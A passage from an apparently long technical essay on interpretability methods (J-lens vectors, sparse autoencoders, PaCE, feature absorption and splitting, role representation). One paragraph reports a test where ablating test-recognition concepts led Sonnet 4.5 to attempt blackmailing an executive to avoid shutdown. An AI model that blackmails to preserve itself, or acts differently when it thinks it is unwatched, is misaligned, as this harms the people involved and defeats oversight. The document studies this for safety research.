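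A similar experiment on multi-step questions avoids this problem by swapping an intermediate concept rather than the answer. Over 90 questions, swapping along the fitted part, now a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors directly (60%). Swapping along the remainder worked in 28% of cases, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the intermediate concept's J-lens coordinates fixed. This is good evidence that most of the effect passes through the J-lens directions. It doesn't show that the 25 vectors are 25 separate concepts, since the swap moves their whole sum at once.

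### Ablating the top ten J-lens vectors

The broadest ablation in the same study removed the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors at each token position, over a range of layers. To avoid deleting the answer itself, Gurnee and colleagues kept the vector for any token that was among the model's ten most likely outputs without the ablation. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

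On questions with an unstated intermediate step, Sonnet 4.5 normally answered almost everything correctly, but under the heavy ablation its accuracy fell to nearly zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the ablation changed the next-token prediction much less. The researchers also ran 14 tasks:

- Even the heavy ablation had almost no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammatical acceptability.
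- Performance fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, recalling trivia, multi-step questions, translation and writing sonnets.
- School-level maths problems held up much better when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.

Gurnee and colleagues write that they zeroed the activation's "projection onto each" of the ten vectors, which could mean subtracting ten separately computed projections, removing them in sequence or projecting out their span. As the dog example shows, these can leave very different activations when vectors overlap, and top-ranked J-lens vectors often represent near-synonyms. If they subtracted the projections separately, the model may have failed because the activation contained the opposite of the concept the task required. The model could still do some tasks after the ablation,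 but that doesn't rule this out, because a reversed concept would mostly harm tasks that use the concept.

Overlap also weakens the protection of likely outputs, because ablating similar vectors lowers a token's score even if its own vector is spared. In our first example, we removed only the dog vector, yet puppy lost most of its score.

The ambiguity matters most in a test where the model acts as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The researchers ablated 28 tokens that they associated with recognising a test, including *fake*, *faker*, *fictional*, *simulation*, *simulate* and *simulator*. After the ablation, Sonnet 4.5 called the scenario a test in its reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. If the ablation only removed the component these tokens share, it removed the model's recognition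 of the test. If it reversed that component, the activation may have represented the situation as especially real, which is different from removing a concept.

### Removing concepts after a joint fit

*PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, aimed to make models safer by fitting many concepts jointly and removing undesirable ones. The researchers built a dictionary from 40,000 common English words. GPT-4 wrote about 30 sentences for each word, and the researchers derived a concept vector from the target model's activations on them. They fitted each activation with 10,000 of these vectors, using an L1 penalty and a penalty on the squared coefficients. GPT-4 also sorted the concepts into benign and undesirable ones, and the method set the coefficients of the top 50 undesirable concepts to zero. It kept the part of the activation that the fit didn't explain, which might contain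 useful information such as grammar.

Luo and colleagues prove that projection is a special case of this method. If the dictionary contains only undesirable concepts and the fit has no penalty, subtracting the fitted sum is the same as projecting out the span of those concepts' vectors. Including benign concepts can change the result because the fit can attribute part of the activation to them. In the paper's example, removing *red* from *red apple* by projection also removes some of *apple*, while a fit that includes both vectors can leave *apple* intact.

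"PaCE: Parsimonious Concept Engineering for Large Language Models" compares PaCE with projection on Llama 2 chat models, using prompts that had made the original model produce harmful responses. For prompts about physical harm, the 13-billion-parameter model's safety score was 99.3% with PaCE and 51.4% with projection. PaCE also reduced the model's score less on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The same model scored 54.9% unmodified, 54.1% with PaCE and 52.9% with projection.

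But the projection removed a single vector, *harmful*, while PaCE removed up to 50. A further test on the 7-billion-parameter model suggests that this difference matters a lot. When PaCE fitted 10,000 concepts but removed only *harmful*, its safety score was 57.6%. When it used GPT-4's selection and removed 50 concepts, the score was 76.5%. Projection averaged about 59% for this model over the nine categories of the main comparison. If the prompts are comparable, fitting the concepts jointly gave no clear safety advantage when both methods removed one concept.

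Luo and colleagues expected projection with the same 50 concepts to move the activation too far from the original, so they didn't test it. This is a good reason not to subtract 50 projections separately, but projecting out the span of the 50 concept vectors would have been a reasonable comparison. Sparsity may not have been the main benefit either. A fit with only the squared penalty, which doesn't make coefficients exactly zero, scored 68.9% on safety, compared with 66.5% for a pure L1 penalty and 72.0% for the two combined.

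*SCoCCA* (2026) makes similar edits in models that combine images and text, either setting one concept's coefficient to zero or moving its weight to another concept. Moving the weight can successfully change the concept but also alter the rest of the image. To check for this, *SCoCCA* subtracts the old concept's average direction from the original image vector and the new concept's average direction from the edited vector, then compares what is left.

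### Controls for an intervention

To show that a concept caused an effect, we need to compare the intervention with a change that is otherwise similar. The two changes should have the same length, since any large enough change can disrupt a model. Using random directions as the control doesn't automatically ensure this. The best of many random directions fits an activation much better than one chosen in advance, so removing top-ranked vectors would change the activation more than removing arbitrary ones, even if the ranking were meaningless.

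Gurnee and colleagues included a random-direction control in the multi-step test but don't report whether it matched the ablation's length. They did match the length at each layer and position when they tested how the top-ten ablation affected the model's descriptions of experience. The ablation greatly reduced experiential language, while the main controls left it near its usual level.

The control should also remove the same number of independent directions. Counting vectors isn't enough if they overlap; three dog words, for example, span only two dimensions. Without this match, a method can look better just because it edits more of the space, which may have happened with PaCE. Some of the additional controls in the experience test met this condition by weakening the activation along ten directions from other dictionaries.

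Finally, the control vectors should overlap with each other, and with the rest of the activation, about as much as the tested ones do, so a vector for a related concept is a better control than a random direction. In one test, the model was given a description of France and had to name a different country. Removing the *France* vector in layers 38 to 54 made it wrongly name France about five times as often. An equally large change along another country's vector had a much smaller effect, so what country vectors have in common can't fully explain the result.

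Meeting all three conditions at once can be difficult. Randomly rotating the dictionary preserves the overlaps between its vectors, but the rotated copies of the top ten will usually have low scores on the activation. To make the control as large as the ablation, we would have to subtract more than the activation contains along those directions, which would reverse its components there instead of removing them. A fairer control is to rank the whole rotated dictionary and remove the span of its own top ten, so that both sets of vectors are selected the same way. We should then report any remaining difference in length alongside the result.

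## What should count as one distinct active concept?

An intervention can show that a direction affects the model's output, but not whether that direction represents one concept, part of one, or several. Counting concepts requires a rule for which vectors qualify, and existing rules can give different results even on a tiny dictionary.

Suppose the dictionary contains dog, puppy, hound and rain, and the activation is 2 dog + 1 puppy + 1 rain = (2.8, 0.6, 1). Only two later components read this activation. One reads along the puppy direction to detect whether the animal is young, and the other reads along the hound direction to detect whether it hunts.

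| Criterion | Values for dog, puppy, hound, rain | Active concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Projection score above 1.1 | 2.8, 2.6, 1.2, 1 | dog, puppy, hound |
| Nonzero coefficient in a joint sparse fit | 2, 1, 0, 1 | dog, puppy, rain |
| Gain in fit above 0.5 | 1.44, 0.36, 0, 1 | dog, rain |
| Separate effect on later components | no, yes, yes, no | puppy, hound |

The projection score is the input a component receives, which is 2.6 for the component used to judge age. Scores can also detect a single named concept well. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested how well the first letter of a word can be read from activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B. A linear probe, which is a direction and a threshold fitted to labelled examples, did better than the best-matching vector from any SAE tested. But in our example, leakage gives hound a higher score than rain, so no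 threshold can include rain and exclude hound.

The joint fit gets this activation right, so it is the better choice for a short list of what an activation contains. It fails when a wrong list fits just as well, as when it turned 1 puppy + 1 hound into 1.25 dog + 0.25 hound. It also sets no minimum strength, so a vector that only fits noise would count as an active concept.

That minimum is a gain in fit beyond chance, and the occupancy figure of about 25 J-lens vectors depends on it. This rule is sensible for counting, but similar concepts can keep each other from being counted. Here, "puppy" misses the cutoff because "dog" can replace most of it.

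When we are explaining the model's behaviour, a concept should count as distinct if it has a separate causal effect. By this criterion, dog isn't distinct because all its influence passes through the puppy and hound readings, but hound is, even though no earlier layer wrote it. The answer depends on which effects we test. For example, if the text went on to ask about the weather, some component would have to read rain. A concept can also fail the test because another copy elsewhere in the model compensates for its removal.

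### The shortest description

The criteria in the table apply to one activation at a time. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) instead evaluate a dictionary by how briefly it describes a whole collection of activations. The description contains the dictionary, counted once, and a list of active vectors and their coefficients for each activation. The best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits in total while reconstructing the activations to within a chosen error.

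If *k* of *n* vectors are active and each coefficient takes *B* bits, one activation costs at most about

*k*(*B* + log₂ *n*)

because we have to send each coefficient and say which vector it belongs to. Fewer active vectors make the message shorter, but usually require a larger dictionary, which makes each vector more expensive to name.

An SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active vectors out of 25,000 and 7 bits per coefficient uses 1,405 bits to describe each token's activation. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at the same precision, takes 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate vector for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one vector is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. Naming the vector takes 1,999 bits and giving its coefficient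 takes 7, for a total of 2,006.

The SAE still has the shortest message, though by much less. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance and the other two methods lose nothing. On the other hand, none of the figures includes the bits needed to send the dictionary, which would rule out the method that has a vector for every text.

They also trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. SAEs with few active vectors and a large dictionary learned something close to whole digits, while those with many active vectors and a small dictionary learned small fragments or dense patterns. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose vectors looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging because pen strokes are a natural way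 to break up a digit, but a digit is much easier to judge by eye than an activation in a language model.

Description length also gives a rule for when a combination deserves its own vector. Suppose *dog* and *leash* are each present in 10% of texts. We could use two vectors, or three that are never active together: *dog without leash*, *leash without dog* and *dog with leash*. Both dictionaries reconstruct everything exactly. If we only record whether each vector is active, the formulas of Ayonrinde and colleagues give:

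| Texts with both | Average active, two vectors | Average active, three vectors | Bits, two vectors | Bits, three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Sparsity favours three vectors in both cases. Description length favours them only when dogs and leashes occur together often.

However, the two dictionaries carry the same information. A code that took the connection between *dog* and *leash* into account would need the same number of bits for either dictionary, 0.68 when 8% of texts have both concepts. The table shows a difference because the formulas encode each vector separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues require this because, they argue, people can't keep track of every interaction among thousands of features, so we should be able to understand each one alone and add up the explanations. This is a good reason to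 prefer one dictionary for human readers, but it isn't evidence about which directions the model uses.

By the same reasoning, listing dog, puppy and rain from a dictionary of four vectors takes 3 × (7 + 2) = 27 bits. If dog and puppy always occurred in the ratio 2 to 1, we could add one vector for the mixture, and the list would take 2 × (7 + log₂ 5) = 18.6 bits. The new vector consists of three numbers, or 21 bits, so after three such activations it would have saved more bits than it takes to store. By this criterion, dog and puppy are one concept in a collection where their ratio is always the same and two in a collection where they vary freely. The criterion is therefore useful for choosing between dictionaries, but we can't use it to count the concepts in a single activation until we have chosen the collection.

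### When one concept has several vectors

Dividing *dog* into dogs with and without a leash is an example of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several vectors where a smaller one has a single vector. A vector for mathematics may split into one for algebra and one for geometry. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one vector for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l.

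To find such cases, they trained a probe on the most useful SAE coefficient for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. A clear jump in accuracy from adding a coefficient suggests that the concept is split across the vectors. For L, accuracy jumped with the second coefficient. This kind of split does little harm, because both halves are easy to recognise, and whether we want one concept or two depends on whether we care about capital letters.

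*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that SAEs trained for a task in GPT-2 small could split a two-way distinction into many less interpretable vectors. They could also miss a concept that mattered to the task because another concept was slightly stronger.

In vision models, SAEs can split one concept between neighbouring parts of an image. Mencattini and colleagues found different SAE vectors responding to neighbouring patches of the same region. They attribute part of the problem to the training objective, which adds up a separate error and sparsity penalty for each patch, so shuffling the patches doesn't change the total. The total is also no lower when one *grass* vector covers a whole lawn than when five vectors each cover part of it. They cite earlier work with the same criticism of SAEs for language models, where training treats neighbouring tokens as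 unrelated.

Spatial-SAE represents each patch as the sum of two parts. The encoder first estimates what the patch shares with its surroundings, using only the neighbouring patches. It then encodes what is left, such as an edge or a small object, with a separate set of vectors. Training penalises differences between the shared parts of neighbouring patches.

The spatial version was tested on artificial data with known concepts, using 300 settings for each of four types of SAE. It identified the active concepts better in every setting for TopK and BatchTopK, and in 85% of settings for ReLU, but its reconstruction was always worse for these three types. For JumpReLU, it was better on both measures in every setting.

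They then tried real activations from the vision model DINOv2, using photographs in which people had labelled each region. For each label, they found the SAE vector that detected it best and compared its accuracy with a linear probe's. With TopK, the vectors' average accuracy rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's. Reconstruction again became worse, mainly for detail that changes from patch to patch.

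The artificial data did not come from the exact model that Spatial-SAE assumes, which makes the result more convincing. But the data contained concepts that spread over neighbouring patches, and the labels on the photographs are also regions. The tests therefore show that the penalty helps to find concepts that cover regions, but they are weaker evidence about concepts such as edges. The result is also another reason not to choose between dictionaries by reconstruction error alone.

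### When one vector contains several concepts

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting. It occurs when one concept always implies another, as the word *short* implies *starts with S*. An SAE can add some of the *starts with S* direction to its vector for *short*. It can then leave the *starts with S* vector inactive on that word and reconstruct the activation just as well with one coefficient instead of two.

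Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a small experiment. They represented four concepts as perpendicular vectors in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four vectors of its own. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. They then let the second concept appear only when the first was present. The SAE's vector for the first concept still pointed in the right direction, but the encoder no longer activated that vector when the second concept was present. The SAE's vector for the second concept became the sum of the two concepts' vectors. They also prove that absorption lowers the SAE's training loss in this setup.

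A better fit wouldn't solve the problem. Call the two perpendicular concepts A and B. The SAE's dictionary then contains A and the sum of A and B scaled to length 1. For an activation of 1 A + 1 B, a joint sparse fit uses only the second vector, with a coefficient of 1.41. A's coefficient is zero, and adding A wouldn't improve the fit. But A's projection score is still 1, the same as if A were active alone, so a threshold on the score detects A when the coefficient and the gain in fit do not.

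The same thing happens in real SAEs. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one vector responded to most words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.) But this vector was inactive on *short*, which the model can spell. A vector for variants of the word *short* was active instead. Its cosine with the probe for S was 0.12, about a fifth of the general vector's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

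To check whether the model used this component, Chanin and colleagues measured how much higher the model scored the correct first letter than the others. Setting the *short* vector's coefficient to zero changed this difference far more than zeroing any other vector's coefficient. When they removed the probe's direction from the vector before zeroing, the effect was no longer significant. So one entry on the list represented at least two things, a particular word and its first letter, and only the first letter mattered for this task. A causal test of the whole vector wouldn't have distinguished the two.

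One study found absorption in all of the several hundred language model SAEs it tested, and changing an SAE's size or its number of active vectors wasn't enough to prevent it. An inactive vector therefore may not mean that the concept is absent. For example, a vector that seems to track deception might stay inactive on the kinds of deception that have their own vectors.

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a format that would remove some of the incentive for absorption. With *animal* and *bird*, an ordinary SAE can save a coefficient by using one vector for birds and another for all other animals. Their format first records whether *animal* is active, and records whether *bird* is active only if *animal* is. If 10% of texts mention an animal and 3% a bird, this raises the average number of active vectors from 0.10 to 0.13 but lowers the description length from 0.560 to 0.557 bits. By their formulas,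 the hierarchy always gives a shorter description, but the difference here is so small that I wouldn't rely on description length alone to prevent absorption.

### Does a larger dictionary find the true units?

Splitting is a problem partly because the results so far don't support the idea that larger dictionaries keep dividing concepts until they reach some smallest unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues used meta-SAEs to show that vectors from a large SAE often decompose into several vectors from a smaller one. The more specific vector is then a combination of more general ones, so it would be odd to call it the more basic unit.

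Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, describe a similar difficulty with an older method, nonnegative matrix factorisation. It approximates all the activations using a fixed number of vectors and requires both the vectors and their coefficients to be nonnegative. If we ask for 37 vectors instead of 36, all of the original 36 may change. Singular value decomposition, which picks perpendicular directions in order of how much they explain, keeps the earlier directions when we ask for more, but those directions aren't necessarily concepts. Hänni and colleagues conclude that finding the right features by nonnegative factorisation may require knowing how many there are first.

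SAEs have the same problem. Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes in the sparsity or the dictionary size can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error. Automatic interpretability scores may not show which dictionary is better either, because even random dictionaries can reach similar scores, according to earlier work that Rocchi and colleagues cite.

They propose using human-labelled concepts as a partial check. If a nonnegative sum of a few SAE vectors reproduces the direction for a labelled concept, the SAE has recovered that concept. The SAE may also contain many concepts that nobody has labelled. This is a reasonable test of whether a dictionary can express the concepts we expect to find. But it doesn't determine which concepts count as distinct, since a dictionary with vectors only for puppy and hound would pass the test for dog.

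### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. For example, some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and the number of vectors used to describe that circle can be arbitrary. Three vectors placed 120 degrees apart are enough for an exact reconstruction, because any point on the circle is a sum of nonnegative multiples of at most two of them. With seven vectors, one for each day, only one has to be active at a time. If the model also represents positions between the days, and we still allow only one active vector, we need 32 vectors to keep the squared error below 1% everywhere on the circle.

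The same circle gives three, seven or 32 concepts, depending on how we limit the list. The participation ratio of the vectors is 2 in each case, which is the correct number of dimensions for the plane, but we can't tell from it that the activations lie on a circle.

It might be better to treat the plane as one concept with two coordinates. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow this by counting a group of related vectors as one multi-dimensional feature if we can understand the group without looking at the vectors outside it. Whether this is right for the days of the week depends on how the model uses them. A component that works out which day comes three days after Tuesday has to rotate the point, which requires both coordinates, so for this component the circle is one concept. A component that only checks for a weekend can use a single direction, the one halfway between Saturday and Sunday, so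 here *weekend* is a concept of its own.

### Is *elephant* a concept or a bundle of attributes?

Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment in which different components of a model use different concepts. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activation space. Fifty directions in this subspace correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal's vector is a particular mixture of them. Some components read along the *elephant* direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read a single attribute, such as furriness, to infer that an animal may be a problem for someone with allergies. The size direction also represents the size of houses and economies.

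We can write an activation in this space as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes. If we use animals, the lookup of elephant facts is simple, but a component that reads size has small connections to a thousand animals. If we use attributes, the allergy component is simple, but the lookup depends on all fifty attributes. Using both sets together doesn't help, because each sum already equals the whole activation, so adding them gives twice the activation.

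Three of our vectors show the problem. Puppy and hound are perpendicular, so we can treat them as two attributes, and dog = 0.8 puppy + 0.6 hound as the animal. On an activation of 1 dog, components that read along dog, puppy and hound receive 1, 0.8 and 0.6. All three readings are correct, but we can't use them as coefficients, because 1 dog + 0.8 puppy + 0.6 hound equals 2 dog. Halving all three corrects the sum, but then only half of what the dog component receives comes from dog's own coefficient.

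One critic replied that the attributes are the real units, because *elephant* is just a set of attributes that tend to co-occur. A separate elephant concept would require a label direction that stays the same even when the elephant is tiny, pink and trunkless. The proposer agreed that this model couldn't set all fifty attributes freely and still represent an elephant. But the model could add a moderate amount of *tiny* to *elephant*, with interference of about 1/√50 ≈ 0.14. Some components also respond specifically to the elephant direction, so a description in terms of attributes alone would obscure what those components do, much as one in terms of individual neurons would.

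Sparse coding with an L1 penalty can recover the right concepts from an overcomplete dictionary when an activation is the sum of a few dictionary vectors. The critic also expected this to settle the question, but here only a few animals are active at once, while many attributes are. A sparse fit would return one elephant and no attributes, even though other components read the attributes.

Another critic considered a model that learns something new, such as how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble. If an elephant is only a bundle of attributes, new components might read a bundle that includes the Scrabble score while old components still read the previous bundle. The old and new components would then share no *elephant* concept. The proposer pointed out that an ordinary label direction could also shift during training, leaving old and new components with slightly different versions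 of it.

I think the proposer is right about the mathematics. When the directions are linearly dependent, no list of coefficients can match what every component reads, and sparsity only picks one of the possible lists. The critics are right that a bundle is a weaker kind of concept than a label that survives changes in the attributes. We could test this in a real model. But nobody has shown how often real models resemble the example, and such cases could be rare.

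Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes a more general version of the argument. Decomposing activations on their own tends to find features that explain the statistics of the activations, but the model's computations may not use those features. In the post's comments, defenders of the argument concede that it is "not a knockdown argument" but maintain that activations may contain structure the model doesn't use.

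One way to avoid the problem is to start from the components and record which directions they read from and write to. In the thought experiment, this would find both *elephant* and *size*. It would also drop the assumption, made by every joint sparse fit, that the concepts must add up to the activation.

### Who did what to whom

Even a correct list of concepts leaves out how they are related. The list would be the same whether a model planned to deceive its user or a user planned to deceive the model, but only in the first case would the model pose a danger. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space records who has which role in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT.

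They wrote 600 sets of four sentences, such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer was treated by the doctor". In each set, the same person appears both as the one acting and the one acted on, and is mentioned both first and second, so word order alone doesn't reveal the role. They recorded activations about three quarters of the way through each model and used nonnegative orthogonal matching pursuit to fit each activation with up to 16 J-lens vectors. Then they trained linear probes to recover the role from the whole activation, the fitted J-space part, the remainder, and the activation's projection onto a random 16-dimensional subspace. Guessing would be right half the time.

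| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The probes recovered roles almost perfectly from the whole activation and did nearly as well without the J-space part. They did slightly worse with the J-space part alone than with the random subspace. More flexible probes didn't change this ranking.

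Most of the fall from about 98% to 58% comes from reducing the activation to so few dimensions. The random subspace already accounts for 86% of the drop in Qwen and 96% in the two Gemma models, and the J-space part is only 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points worse. The control isn't an exact match, because the random subspace is the same for every sentence, while the fit selects J-lens vectors separately for each one. The J-lens vectors seem to carry no more information about roles than arbitrary directions do, which is notable because they are supposed to show what the model is thinking about.

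The near-perfect accuracy did not hold when Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on some pairs of people and tested them on another. At the end of the sentence, accuracy fell below chance for every source, including the whole activation. At the word for the person, the whole activation gave 59 to 64% and the J-space part 51 to 52%. In Qwen3.6-27B, the random subspace gave 71%, compared with 59% for the whole activation, which is hard to explain if the probes were detecting a general representation of roles.

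Pushing the activation along a direction fitted to roles could change the answer to a question such as "Who treated someone?", but it changed the difference between the two roles no more than pushing along the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence. This is weak evidence against the role direction having a causal function, because a separate check of the editing method failed. Swapping the J-lens components of two people barely changed the output in any of the models.

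The researchers also removed the span of the ten most active J-lens vectors at the word for the person. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on a control question about which person matched a professional description stayed at 92%. Removing a random subspace of the same size caused almost no damage specific to roles. The result held for three versions of the lens. Qwen3.6-27B showed no comparable damage, and the test was inconclusive for Gemma-3-12B because accuracy on the control question also fell.

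Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports the model's statements about roles but not the representation it uses to work them out. The ablation in Gemma-3-27B-IT doesn't fully fit this conclusion, because removing J-lens directions harmed the model's handling of roles even though a probe could hardly read the roles from those directions. This result is a reason for caution about any claim that the J-space plays no part in assigning roles.

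A list containing *doctor*, *lawyer* and *treat* doesn't show who treated whom, so we shouldn't read it as a sentence. If *deceive*, *model* and *user* appear together, that is a reason to investigate, but the list doesn't show who is deceiving whom. The model may still represent the roles even when the list omits them, since the three models answered between 79% and 99% of the role questions correctly without any intervention.

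A list of active vectors could still record roles if the dictionary had separate vectors for *doctor as the one acting* and *doctor as the one acted on*, and if the model has such directions. Every person would then have two entries, which may seem redundant but would let us tell who did what.
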